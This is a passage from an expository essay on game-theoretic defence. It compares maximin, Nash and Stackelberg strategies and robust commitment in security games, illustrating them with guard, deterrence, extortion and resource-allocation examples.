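The column player's equilibrium probabilities make the row player indifferent, and in these games they also hold her payoff as low as he can get it, even though he isn't trying to harm her. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that, in general, an equilibrium pays a player exactly her security level if, and only if, her opponent's equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy against her.

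The guard game satisfies all the conditions. The defender's payoffs are *a* = *d* = 0 and *b* = *c* = −1, so the fraction is −1/2. The attacker's security level and equilibrium payoff are both 3/4, so the game is unprofitable for both players.

Tennenholtz has another argument that works with any number of actions. Suppose a player's payoff stays the same when the two players swap actions, and she uses all her actions in equilibrium. Then she can guarantee herself the equilibrium payoff by copying her opponent's equilibrium mixture. The defender's payoffs in the guard game have this symmetry because they depend only on whether guard and attacker are at the same target. If she copies the attacker's equilibrium mixture, her strategy is the coin toss. The method also works in Korzhyk and colleagues' three-target example, where her maximin probabilities are the frequencies with which the attacker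 strikes each target in equilibrium.

### Where the equality fails

The requirement that she use all her actions matters a good deal for security. Suppose the guard game has a third target, C, where the defender still loses 1 if the attacker succeeds, but he gains only 1/2. The old equilibrium survives, with her guarding A three-quarters of the time, B a quarter of the time and C never. He still expects 3/4 from attacking A or B, which is more than he would gain at C, and her payoff is still −1/2. The maximin strategy ignores what he wants, so it guards each target a third of the time, and she loses 2/3 on average wherever he attacks. She therefore loses an extra 1/6 a day on average by protecting a target that he was never going to attack. This extra loss would grow with more such targets.

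Even in games with two actions each, the equality can fail when the maximin strategy is a single action. Tennenholtz gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

The row player's maximin strategy is always to play Bottom, which guarantees her 50. In the only equilibrium, she tosses a coin to choose her move, the column player chooses Left a fifth of the time, and her expected payoff is 52. That is 2 more than maximin guarantees, but her Nash strategy guarantees only 45, so she might prefer maximin.

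The theorem also shows only that the security level equals the payoff in some Nash equilibrium, and some games have better equilibria. Suppose two players vote on which of them will lead, and each gets 1 if the votes agree and 0 if they don't. A player who tosses a coin is guaranteed 1/2 on average, which is also the payoff in the mixed equilibrium. But the game has two other equilibria, in which the players always agree and each gets 1. Maximin is a poor choice if the players have any way to settle on one of those.

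Finally, the comparison assumes that the players choose without seeing each other's strategies. If the attacker in the guard game can observe the defender's strategy, the defender does better with a Stackelberg commitment than with a coin toss. Commitment also beats maximin in Aumann's game, even though that game is unprofitable. If the row player commits to playing Top slightly more than half the time and the column player observes this, he plays Left and she gets nearly 4, while her maximin strategy would still get her 3.

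### Competitive safety strategies

Where the security level falls short of the equilibrium payoff, it may not fall short by much. Tennenholtz measures the gap with a ratio, in the way that computer scientists compare an algorithm that lacks information with one that has it. Take a family of games with more and more players. A strategy is a *C*-competitive safety strategy if, as the number of players grows,

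lim (lowest Nash payoff / payoff that the strategy guarantees) ≤ *C*.

When *C* is 1 the strategy guarantees the whole of the lowest Nash payoff, and when *C* is 2 it guarantees at least half.

His main example concerns network traffic. Each of *n* users sends a message along one of two lines. The fast line is worth *X* and the slow one α*X*, where α is between 1/2 and 1, and the users of a line share its value equally. In equilibrium the users spread out until both lines pay about the same, which is (1 + α)*X*/*n* each. A user who wants a guarantee can choose the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line otherwise. These odds lean towards the slow line just enough that a crowd on either line would cost her the same. The worst that the others can do to her is to split evenly between the lines, and for large *n* the ratio is then

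(1 + α)²/4α.

This is 9/8 when the slow line is half as fast as the other, and it approaches 1 as the speeds become equal. So if the slow line is at least half as fast, she is guaranteed at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff, whatever the other users do. The ratio rises as the slow line gets slower, but once α is below 1/3 she does better by always using the fast line, which keeps the ratio to at most 1 + α even if everybody else uses it too. By choosing the better of the two methods, she keeps the ratio to at most 4/3 and can always guarantee three-quarters of the equilibrium payoff. With more than two lines, Tennenholtz's bound is the average speed divided by the lowest speed, which is a weak guarantee when one line is very slow.

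She would lose the missing ninth if the others split evenly between lines of unequal speed. That split would be against their own interests, since anyone on the slow line could do better by moving. If they behave as the equilibrium predicts, both lines give nearly the same payoff, so her cautious mixture does about as well as any other.

The first-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it, makes this distinction even clearer. There are *n* bidders, and each one's value for the item is a random number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. In equilibrium a bidder with value *v* bids (1 − 1/*n*)*v* and expects to gain *v*ⁿ/*n*. The worst case for her is that all her rivals bid their full values, which leaves them with no profit if they win. She then wins only if every rival's value is below her bid, and her expected gain shrinks to the following fraction of its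 equilibrium level:

((*n* − 1)/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two bidders the fraction is 1/2. As *n* grows, it falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, so the strategy is *e*-competitive. Tennenholtz's proof has *n* as the exponent, which seems to be a slip but does not affect the limit.

The bid that does best in this worst case is the equilibrium bid. A bidder who plans for the worst therefore bids exactly as she would if she trusted the equilibrium, and she loses nothing by planning this way. Spiteful rivals could still inflict a large loss on her, up to 63 percent. Even that figure assumes that they never bid more than the item is worth to them, though a rival who cared only about her loss might well do so. It also assumes that she knows how their values are distributed.

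### When two cautious players outdo two Nash players

So far, maximin has at best matched Nash. Hargreaves Heap and Seven look for games in which it does better. They challenge an old evolutionary argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that people or firms who don't maximise will lose out to those who do. They imagine a population in which some people always play their maximin strategy and others always play their Nash strategy, and compare what each group earns.

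The leading example is a symmetric game with three actions. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are its transpose.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| *y* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| *z* | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use *x* half the time and *y* and *z* a quarter of the time each, and each gets 5.75. The maximin strategy is to play *y* with probability 5/8 and *z* with probability 3/8, which guarantees 5.5. When two maximin players meet, each gets 6.125. When a maximin player meets a Nash player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the Nash player gets 5.625. So maximin players earn more on average if both kinds are equally likely to meet their own kind.

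The defender can get this gain even if the opponent doesn't play maximin. Her maximin strategy earns 5.5 against *x*, 6.5 against *y* and 5.5 against *z*, so her expected payoff is 5.5 plus the probability that he plays *y*. This beats the equilibrium payoff whenever that probability is above 1/4. An opponent who observes her maximin strategy and responds in his own interest will play *y*, which gives him 7.625 and her 6.5. She keeps the gain in this game because his interests happen to align with hers. An opponent who wanted to hurt her would play *x* or *z*, limiting her to 5.5, but he could limit her to 2.5 if she played her Nash strategy.

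Another of their games has no such luck in it:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The row player's maximin strategy is to play Top with probability 1/3, and the column player's is to play Left. If both play these strategies, each gets 7/3, compared with equilibrium payoffs of 3/2 for her and 2 for him. But if he knows her strategy, he does better with Right, which gives him 8/3 and her 2/3. This is her security level, and less than half her equilibrium payoff. She gets 7/3 only if her opponent is also cautious, and an attacker who has studied her defences has no reason to play cautiously.

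In some games, a pair of maximin strategies gives both players more than every Nash equilibrium does. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, for given numbers of actions, these games include an open set in the space of payoffs if and only if both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three. Any game in that set keeps this property when its payoffs change slightly. No such games exist when each player has only two actions, so a gain of this kind is impossible in the guard game.

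Their theorem doesn't establish how common these games are, and the opposite ranking also holds on an open set of games whenever both players have at least two actions. They therefore checked all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions and nine different payoffs, without allowing randomisation. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium. Within that third, planning for the worst case (maximin) leads to the same outcome as Nash in about 73 percent of games. It leaves both players worse off than Nash in 23 percent and better off in 4 percent.

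Comparing the payoffs of different kinds of players can also mislead a defender who is choosing a strategy. In another of their examples, a maximin player gets 8 and an opponent who best-responds to her gets 7. Hargreaves Heap and Seven count this in favour of maximin, but she could have got 9 against the same opponent by choosing a different action. A population biologist might care which kind of player earns more, but a defender cares about what her other strategies would have earned her. The expected-utility objection to maximin begins with that comparison.

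Their model of an arms race is closer to real conflict. Two sides each divide the same resources, *R*, between arms and production, and they split their total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium each side puts half its resources into arms and ends up with 0.5*R*. A side that plays maximin, planning for a fully armed rival, spends less on arms, about 0.41*R*. If both sides do this, each ends up with about 0.59*R*. If only one does and the other responds in its own interest, the cautious side gets about 0.496*R* and its rival about 0.594*R*. A cautious side therefore gains only if its rival is cautious too, but being cautious alone loses it less than 1 percent of its equilibrium payoff. Against a fully armed rival, maximin earns only slightly more than the equilibrium strategy, 0.172*R* compared with 0.167*R*.

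Caution on both sides is perhaps easier to imagine between two defenders than between a defender and an attacker. In the last of their models, two defenders share a system that stays safe if at least one of their protective measures works. Suppose a safe system is worth 1 to each defender, and a measure that works with probability *x* costs its owner *x*². In equilibrium, each relies partly on the other and chooses *x* = 1/3, for a payoff of 0.44. If each assumes the other will do nothing, both choose 1/2 and get 0.5, because the extra protection is worth more than it costs. But if only one makes that assumption and the other knows it, the other cuts back to 1/4. The cautious defender gets 0.375, while her partner gets about 0.56.

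## The case against maximin when the adversary's aims are known

A defender who knows what the attacker wants can often work out what he will do. Maximin makes no use of that knowledge, and its critics think she is irrational to throw it away. Their argument goes like this:

1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs. She judges how likely each outcome is and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.
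2. The adversary's payoffs are evidence of what he will do.
3. Maximin ignores that evidence.
4. Maximin is therefore irrational, except where the response that hurts her most is also the one that suits him best.

Maximin by definition ignores evidence about the opponent. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether a player should act on a forecast of what her opponent will do, and about how much she can infer from his payoffs.

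The exception in the conclusion also needs tightening. In the guard game, the maximin strategy is a coin toss, which makes both strikes equally bad for the defender, so the attacker's preferred strike, on A, is as bad for her as any. But if he is watching, she does better by guarding A on 74 percent of days. A strike on B would then do the most damage, yet he still prefers A. The exception must therefore require that his best response be the worst for her whatever strategy she chooses, not only when she plays maximin. Planning for his response and planning for the worst case would then lead her to the same strategy. Zero-sum games meet this condition, but the guard game doesn't.

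### Attacks that are not worth making

Suppose any attack in the guard game reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.8, and he can instead stay away, which gives both sides 0. The defender's maximin strategy is still to toss a coin, because staying away is never the attacker's worst response for her. The table compares the coin toss with guarding A three-quarters of the time.

| Chance that the guard is at A | His payoff from striking A | His payoff from striking B | What he does | Defender's payoff |
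|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (maximin) | 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | Strikes A | −1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05 | 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05 | Stays away | 0 |

With the same guard and budget, she loses an average of 1/2 per day under one schedule and nothing under the other. Any probability between about 0.73 and 0.8 would keep him away.

The schedule that deters him is her minimax strategy. It limits his best payoff from attacking to 0.75 before costs, the lowest she can achieve, so if it doesn't deter him, no schedule will. The coin toss deters him only if an attack costs him more than 1.5. If the cost is between 0.75 and 1.5, a maximin defender suffers attacks that she could have prevented without giving anything up.

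The attacker stays away even if he can't observe the defender's schedule. Whatever schedule he expects, at most one target is worth the attack cost. If he ever attacked that target in equilibrium, she would always guard it, and he would stop. So he doesn't attack in any Nash equilibrium, and she gets 0. Without the attack cost, her Nash payoff was no higher than her security level, so maximin seemed harmless. With the cost, the payoff that maximin guarantees her is 1/2 lower than her payoff in any equilibrium.

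### Chicken and the bank teller

In the game of chicken, both drivers would rather not crash, just as both sides in the deterrence example would rather the attacker stayed at home. A driver who follows maximin always yields, which guarantees her a payoff of 1. An opponent who knows this goes straight and gets 3, so only she gives way to avoid the crash. If she could visibly commit herself to going straight, he would do best to yield, and she would get the 3. Maximin rules this out because he might go straight as well, even though he would then get 0 instead of the 1 he gets by yielding.

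Yielding can still be the right choice. If both yield, each gets 2. If she thinks he will go straight with probability *s*, yielding gives her 2 − *s* on average and going straight gives her 3 − 3*s*, so she should yield whenever *s* is above 1/2. Two drivers who each try to commit first may also both succeed, and crash. The objection to maximin is that it requires her to yield at every value of *s*, even 1 percent.

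Maximin invites extortion. When the economist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on blackmail in 1959, he opened with a case that Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note claiming that she had a glass of acid and two accomplices. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid and handed over $3,420.

Casselman gives the teller illustrative losses of 20 for paying, 0 for refusing if the threat is empty, and 100 for refusing if the robber carries it out. If she would carry it out with probability *p*, his expected loss from refusing is 100*p*, so he should pay only if *p* is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. A maximin teller compares only the worst-case losses, 100 and 20, so he pays at any *p* above zero, and arguably even at zero if he can imagine the acid. Anyone can therefore rob him by claiming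 that a glass of water is acid.

The robber's own payoffs bear on *p*. Throwing acid would bring her a much heavier sentence and no more money, which gives her a reason not to do it. That may not have brought the probability below 1/5, and it is hard to blame the teller for paying. (The woman dropped the bag on the pavement outside and ran away when somebody tried to give it back.)

### Whether to act on a forecast

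Ellsberg had already criticized maximin in zero-sum games, where it seems easiest to defend. In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), he argued that it is often too cautious, and that it suits only a player who is forced into the game and wants only to lose as little as possible.

In the zero-sum guard game where the attacker gains 1 from either target, the defender can guarantee herself at most −1/2, which she does by tossing a coin. But if her records show that this attacker strikes A 70 percent of the time, and he isn't watching her, guarding A every day gives her −0.3. If he tosses a coin too, as the usual defence of her coin toss says a competent attacker would, every schedule gives her −1/2 and she has no reason to prefer the coin toss. The only remaining reason to toss a coin is that he might notice where the guard always stands, which may be an excellent reason but is itself a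 belief about him.

Casselman thinks the maximin reasoning that Ellsberg complained about is hard to fault. His example is a game in which two players each write down H or T. The row player wins a dollar if both write H, loses a dollar if both write T, and otherwise no money changes hands. She should write H, as maximin recommends. But H pays her more than T whatever the other player writes, so she would also write H if she relied on a forecast of the other player's choice, and the example gives no reason to prefer either method.

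Like the reluctant duelist, a defender never asked to be attacked and can at best lose nothing, but this doesn't mean she should ignore what she knows. In the deterrence example, a defender who knows the attacker's costs and wants to lose as little as possible guards A three-quarters of the time.

Maximin is not incoherent either. In any game with finitely many actions, von Neumann's theorem, applied to the defender's payoffs alone, implies that her maximin strategy is a best response to some forecast. In the guard game, for example, the coin toss is a best response if the defender expects the attacker to strike each target equally often. Using maximin amounts to adopting such a forecast, and it is always the one under which her best achievable expected payoff is lowest.

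To act on her own forecast, the defender needs probabilities for what the attacker will do, and these are harder to define than they look. Decision theorists usually measure someone's probability for an event by a bet. If she would be equally happy with a dollar if it rains or a 30 percent chance of a dollar in a lottery, her probability of rain is 0.3. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that this doesn't work against an opponent, because a bet on what he will do, unlike a bet on rain, may change the game. If the defender stood to collect 1 whenever the attacker succeeded at A, she would no longer mind losing A, and an attacker who knew that would expect her to guard B.

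Aumann and Dreze's solution relies only on strategies she really has. With the guard at A, she loses 1 if he strikes B and nothing if he strikes A. If she is indifferent between posting the guard at A and facing a 30 percent chance of losing 1, she is treating a strike on B as having probability 0.3. Aumann and Dreze prove that such probabilities exist, and that she ranks her strategies by expected payoff, if her preferences obey the standard axioms of expected-utility theory and she prefers one option to another when it turns out better whatever the opponent does.

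A maximin player violates the standard axioms. If the attacker isn't watching, she rates "always guard A" at −1, because he might strike B, and "always guard B" at −1 too. The axioms require a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either, but she rates it at −1/2. People with no idea of the probabilities might reasonably reject the axioms here, but a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs knows at least something about the probabilities.

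A more drastic reply is that expected utility was never meant for games. The economist Marco Mariotti argued in 1995 that decisions against opponents may need principles quite different from those for individual choice. If he is right, the objection's first premise fails. But that wouldn't make maximin the right principle, and maximin does badly in the deterrence example by nearly any standard that counts the defender's losses.

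### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should form a probability distribution over what the opponent will do, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. They did not specify how to form the distribution. According to Aumann and Dreze, Kadane and Larkey proposed abandoning equilibrium altogether and using fields such as cognitive psychology to predict the opponent's behavior.

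On this view, the difference between zero-sum and other games seems unimportant. The opponent's aims matter only for predicting his behaviour, and once the player has her forecast she can ignore them. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly became more important, presumably because she can learn from earlier rounds.

John Harsanyi had defended maximin in unprofitable games in the 1960s. In a comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) objected that the paper ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Forecasts that leave this out can be self-defeating.

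In the original guard game, attacks have no cost and the attacker isn't watching the defender. If she expects him to strike A because he values it more, she guards A every day, and an attacker who can follow her reasoning strikes B. The only forecast that can remain correct when he follows her reasoning is the equilibrium one, that he strikes each target half the time.

This is a problem for the premise that his payoffs are evidence of what he will do. If A were worth 30 to him, he would still strike it half the time, and she would guard it more. And if he strikes each target half the time, all her schedules are equally good, including the coin toss. Harsanyi's reply therefore supports maximin here, as it does in other unprofitable games.

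It gives no such protection once attacks are costly and the attacker can see the schedule. His payoffs then predict his behaviour very well, because he only has to pick the highest of three numbers. A forecaster who expects him to follow his interests and a game theorist who solves for the equilibrium both conclude that he will stay away if she guards A three-quarters of the time.

How rational the opponent is is a question of fact. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, presents this as the core of Kadane and Larkey's position. They hold that the rules of rationality don't determine what a player should believe about other people's rationality, any more than they determine what she should believe about their aims. Morgan and Sefton's experiments give this position some support, since a player who assumed either Nash or maximin play in them would often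 have been wrong.

Harsanyi's answer was that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality of each other. The two sides may differ little in practice. Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a player might base her forecast on both the strategic features of the game and what she knows of her opponent's psychology. A defender who did that would start from the attacker's best response and adjust it for his known habits, but would have no obvious reason to adjust it towards whatever hurts her most.

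### Storms and terrorists

Governments that protect towns face both hazards that don't respond to defences and enemies who do. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, work out how to divide a limited budget in each case. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an enemy is to spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing the money in proportion.

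Suppose a government has 5 units of money to protect two towns. A disaster would do 10 units of damage in town A or 6 in town B, and each unit of money prevents 2 units of damage if spent in A or 1 if spent in B. If the threat is a storm that is equally likely to hit either town, the government should spend everything in A, which leaves damage of 0 there and 6 in B, or 3 on average. But an enemy who wants to do as much damage as possible would then hit B. Against him, the government should spend 3 in A and 2 in B, which limits the damage to 4 whichever town he hits.

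That enemy is a zero-sum attacker, and the even spread is the maximin strategy. Real attackers may have other priorities. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, calls it unrealistic to assume that both sides value targets alike. Because of their propaganda value, icons such as the Statue of Liberty may attract terrorists out of proportion to the lives and money that would be lost in an attack.

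*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a game in which the attacker's and defender's interests need not be opposed. In Blotto games, two sides divide their resources among several fronts, usually at the same time. In Powell's version, the defender allocates her resources first, and the attacker sees the allocation before picking a site. In equilibrium, the defender plays her minimax strategy without randomising, and the attacker then strikes whichever of his most preferred sites is the one where she would lose least.

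Suppose that damage in B is worth twice as much to the attacker as the same damage in A. The government should spend 2 in A and 3 in B. An attack would then do damage of 6 in A or 3 in B. The attacker values both at 6, and he strikes B. (Moving slightly more money to A would make him strictly prefer B.) The table gives the government's loss for each division of the money.

| Money spent in A and B | Storm, on average | Attacker who wants the most damage | Attacker who prefers B |
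|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 and 2 (maximin) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |

A government that uses maximin loses 4 whatever happens. That is 1 more than necessary against a storm or an attacker who prefers B. But a government that plans for the attacker who prefers B loses 6 if it faces the one who wants the most damage.

A defender who knows the attacker's aims also has to worry about protecting a target too well. Bier finds that extra security at one site can raise the expected loss, even when it is free, because it diverts attacks to more valuable sites. In the example, suppose the government has spent 2 in A and 3 in B, then receives a free unit that it can use only in B. The damage from an attack on B falls to 2, so the attacker turns to A, and the loss doubles from 3 to 6. Under maximin, the free unit counts as harmless because the worst possible loss was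 already 6. Bier adds that occasional small attacks may be a sign that a defence is working.

People sometimes take the contrast between storms and terrorists as an argument against forecasting attacks at all. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to estimating the probability of terrorist attacks the way engineers estimate the probability of accidents, because terrorists research their options before deciding what to do. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, terrorists hijacked fewer planes and kidnapped more people. This is a good objection to giving each target a fixed probability of attack, but it doesn't apply to forecasting how the attacker will respond to each defence, which is what the objection to maximin requires.

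Some spending protects against both strategic and chance threats. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, includes threats with both components, such as disease, which may come from a bioterrorist or break out naturally. Planning for the worst case would ignore the likelihood of a natural outbreak, even though the government can roughly estimate it from past outbreaks and natural outbreaks aren't planned in response to health spending.

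### Replies in defence of maximin

Deterrence can be better than maximin even when the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs exactly. In the deterrence example, suppose she guards A three-quarters of the time and has a probability *e* of being wrong about him. If he strikes B whenever she is wrong, which is the worst he can do, she loses 0.75*e* on average. Under the maximin coin toss, she loses 0.5 on average if he attacks. If he would attack under the coin toss, deterrence is therefore better unless she thinks she is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right (*e* > 2/3).

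The answer changes if mistakes do much more harm. Okamoto and colleagues describe a sender who can send a convoy along either of two roads. If the convoy is on the road that is attacked, the harm is 102 on the top road and 3 on the bottom road. Maximin uses the top road with probability 3/105, which makes the average harm about 2.9 whichever road is attacked. Now suppose that the attacker loses 100 by attacking the top road and can watch the convoys. He prefers to attack the bottom road as long as the sender uses the top one less than 103/105 of the time. If the sender stays just below that limit, the attacker chooses the road that the convoy hardly ever takes, and the average harm is about 0.06.

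But if his cost is slightly lower than the sender thinks, he attacks the top road and the average harm is about 100. A 3 percent chance of this mistake is enough to make maximin the better of the two plans. The sender can also guard against the mistake by leaving a margin. If the cost is certainly at least 90, using the top road 93/105 of the time keeps the attacker on the bottom road, and the average harm is still only about 0.34. Imperfect knowledge is usually a reason to leave such a margin. The resulting plan becomes maximin if the margin has to cover an attacker whose cost is zero.

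Attackers also make mistakes. When the defender in the deterrence example guards A three-quarters of the time, the attacker is better off staying away by only 0.05, and no other schedule would give her a wider margin. A careless attacker might well strike anyway. If he chooses his target at random, she loses 1/2 on average per strike, the same amount she would lose every day against a careful attacker if she guarded by coin toss. The coin toss would be the better schedule only if his errors were frequent and mostly strikes on B. Her forecast should allow for his errors, but she has no reason to expect them to be the ones that hurt her most.

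Manipulation is a more serious problem for the forecaster. An attacker who knows she is studying him can distort her forecast by acting to mislead her. Maximin is immune to this because it uses no information from him. That makes it a sensible fallback when everything she knows about his aims comes from behaviour he can easily fake. She needs it less when she can check his aims against things he doesn't control, such as the resale price of what he steals or the cost of the equipment he would need.

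## Defending when the adversary's aims are unknown

Most defenders know something about what their attackers want, but not everything. A museum may be sure that thieves prefer its diamonds to its furniture without knowing by how much. The museum would need the thieves' exact payoffs to find a Stackelberg commitment, while a maximin strategy would not use the preference at all. Robust commitment is a compromise that uses whatever bounds the defender can place on the attacker's payoffs.

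### Robust commitment

The defender first lists every attacker type that she can't rule out. This list is her uncertainty set, *U*. For each schedule, she works out which attack each type would choose in his own interest, and which of those attacks would hurt her most. She then commits to the schedule for which that attack hurts least. If *b*ₜ(*x*) is the best response of type *t* to the schedule *x*, she chooses *x* to reach

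max over *x* of [ min over *t* in *U* of *d*(*x*, *b*ₜ(*x*)) ].

The inner minimum here covers only the attacks that some type in the set would choose, whereas in maximin it covers every possible attack. If the set contains a single type, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg commitment. If it contains several types and the real attacker is one of them, the defender is guaranteed at least as much as under maximin, because removing attacks from the minimum cannot lower it.

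According to *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013), many worst-case methods in game theory consider the worst thing an opponent might do. Robust commitment considers the worst way the defender's description of the opponent might be wrong. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, apply it to games with several moves and explain why each type of attacker must choose his response after the worst case has fixed his payoffs. The defender could instead look for a schedule to which every type has the same best response, but none may exist. Even if one does, it would make the attacker predictable without necessarily keeping the defender's losses low.

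At the other extreme, the defender may know nothing about the adversary's aims. Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, study the manager of a liquid egg plant who fears that somebody will add a toxin. She doesn't know the attacker's objective, what he has observed or whether he is rational, so Chang and White assume that at every stage he takes the action that is worst for her. They see this as a first step towards measuring the value of understanding him better.

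### When robust commitment is the same as maximin

Suppose the uncertainty set includes the zero-sum type, whose payoffs are the defender's with the signs reversed.

1. Whatever schedule *x* she commits to, the zero-sum type chooses the attack that is worst for her, and no other type can hurt her more, so her worst payoff over the set is min over *y* of *d*(*x*, *y*).
2. Maximin maximises exactly this quantity, so the robust commitment is the maximin strategy.

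This proof does not depend on the probability of the zero-sum type. Suppose the museum has studied twenty kinds of thief and then, to be safe, adds to its list a vandal who only wants to do as much damage as possible. Its robust commitment is now the schedule it would have chosen without studying anyone. Whether to include the vandal therefore matters more than anything the museum could learn about the thieves.

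This happens even without the zero-sum type in the set, as long as for every schedule some type would choose the attack that is worst for the defender. It can be a different type for each schedule. Suppose the attacker in the guard game values B at 1 and A at either 1/2 or 3, whereas the zero-sum type would value them equally. If the defender guards A more than half the time, a strike on B hurts her more, and the attacker who values A at 1/2 will choose it. If she guards A less than half the time, a strike on A hurts her more, and the attacker who values A at 3 will choose it. Her best guarantee therefore comes from guarding each site half the time, even though neither type of attacker is trying to hurt her.

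Knowing something about the attacker doesn't always improve the defender's guarantee. She has to find a schedule that leaves her above her security level whichever attacker type she faces, among those she considers possible, once that type has chosen its attack in response. Ruling out a purely spiteful attacker may not be enough.

### What partial knowledge is worth

Suppose the attacker in the guard game values B at 1 and A at some number that is at least *a*, where *a* is 1 or more. Let *p* again be the probability that the guard is at A. An attacker who values A at α expects α(1 − *p*) from A and *p* from B, so he strikes A as long as *p* is no more than α/(1 + α). (As before, ties go in her favour.) The limit is lowest for the type that values A least. If the defender sets *p* = *a*/(1 + *a*), every type in the set strikes A and her payoff is

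−(1 − *p*) = −1/(1 + *a*).

If she guarded A any more than that, the type that values A at *a* would switch to B, and she would lose more than 1/2.

| Least that A may be worth to him (*a*) | Chance that the guard is at A | Payoff she can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1.5 | 3/5 | −2/5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 | −1/10 |

A defender who knows only that A is worth at least 3 to the attacker does as well as one who knows that it is worth exactly 3. Also learning that it is worth no more than 10 wouldn't help her. Knowing only that he likes A at least as much as B doesn't help either, because he may like them equally, which would make him the zero-sum type. The gains are largest at first. Raising the known minimum, *a*, from 1 to 2 reduces her loss by 1/6 a day, and raising it from 2 to 3 reduces it by another 1/12. Rough knowledge therefore helps her a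 lot, provided that it rules out equal preferences.

Knowing the attacker's costs can help the defender even when knowing his preferences doesn't. Suppose she knows that A is worth at most 3 to him, that B is worth at most 1, and that an attack costs him at least 0.8. He may well value the two targets equally, but the 3/4 schedule from the deterrence example still deters every type, because none expects more than 0.75 from either target before costs. An attacker who values both targets at 1 is no longer the zero-sum type, because he bears a cost that she doesn't receive. Deterrence here depends on the upper limits on what he could gain, which don't hold for an attacker who hates her enough to attack at any cost.

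### Payoff intervals in larger games

Kiekintveld and colleagues apply this reasoning to security games with many targets. The defender specifies a lowest and a highest possible value for each of the attacker's payoffs, but no probabilities for the values in between. For a given schedule, the method finds the lowest expected payoff the attacker could get from each target. The highest of these, *R*, is a payoff he can guarantee himself. Any target that could give him *R* or more belongs to the "potential attack set", and the defender maximises her worst payoff over that set.

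In the guard game, suppose A is worth between 3 and 5 to him and B between 1 and 1.5. Attacking A is then worth at least 3(1 − *p*) to him, and attacking B at most 1.5*p*. B stays out of the potential attack set as long as *p* is below 2/3, so she can hold her loss to just over 1/3. The result is the same as for *a* = 2 because the lowest value of A is twice the highest value of B. If the two intervals overlapped, some type would value the targets equally, and she would have to toss a coin again.

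To solve larger games, the algorithm tests a candidate payoff by checking whether the defender has enough guards to secure it. Each target needs either enough coverage that an attack there leaves the defender with that payoff, or enough that no type would attack it. Since *R* depends on the schedule, the algorithm tries each target as the one that determines *R*. It then raises or lowers the candidate payoff and repeats the check. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300 targets.

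In tests on 200 random games, the robust schedules did slightly worse than schedules built on the estimated payoffs when the attacker's payoffs matched those estimates exactly. When the attacker always chose the worst target for the defender, the robust schedules tended to do better as the intervals widened. This is expected from the theorem, because a wider set contains more types that would choose harmful attacks, so the schedule moves towards maximin.

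A second experiment compared intervals with probabilities. The attacker's payoffs came from known distributions, and the researchers turned each distribution into an interval around its mean. They judged the schedules by their average payoff, which should favour methods that use the probabilities directly. The interval method still performed best when the distributions were uniform, and came slightly behind the best sampling methods when they were bell-shaped. Ignoring the uncertainty and using only the means did poorly in every case. But the researchers chose the interval widths by trying eight settings and keeping the best. When the payoffs were more uncertain, the best intervals generally covered a smaller fraction of the possible values, so leaving the more extreme types out of the set may help when the aim is a good average.

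Random games can also make defence look easier than it is. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) prove in *GUARD* that when there are many targets, and the two sides' values for them are independent random numbers between zero and one, even a single guard can bring the defender's expected loss close to zero. Presumably some target then attracts the attacker but hardly matters to the defender. This is less of a concern for the two experiments on schedule quality, in which the defender's smallest possible loss from a successful attack was half her largest.

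### A malicious attacker who needs something for himself

Some attackers want to hurt the defender but must also secure a minimum payoff for themselves. Zhang and Morsky (2025), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, call such a player partially malicious. Among the strategies that guarantee him that minimum, he picks the one that hurts the defender most. The defender therefore solves a maximin problem in which the attacker is limited to those strategies. Her payoff is linear in the probabilities he assigns to his actions, so she only needs to check the corners of the set he chooses from, which she can do with a linear program.

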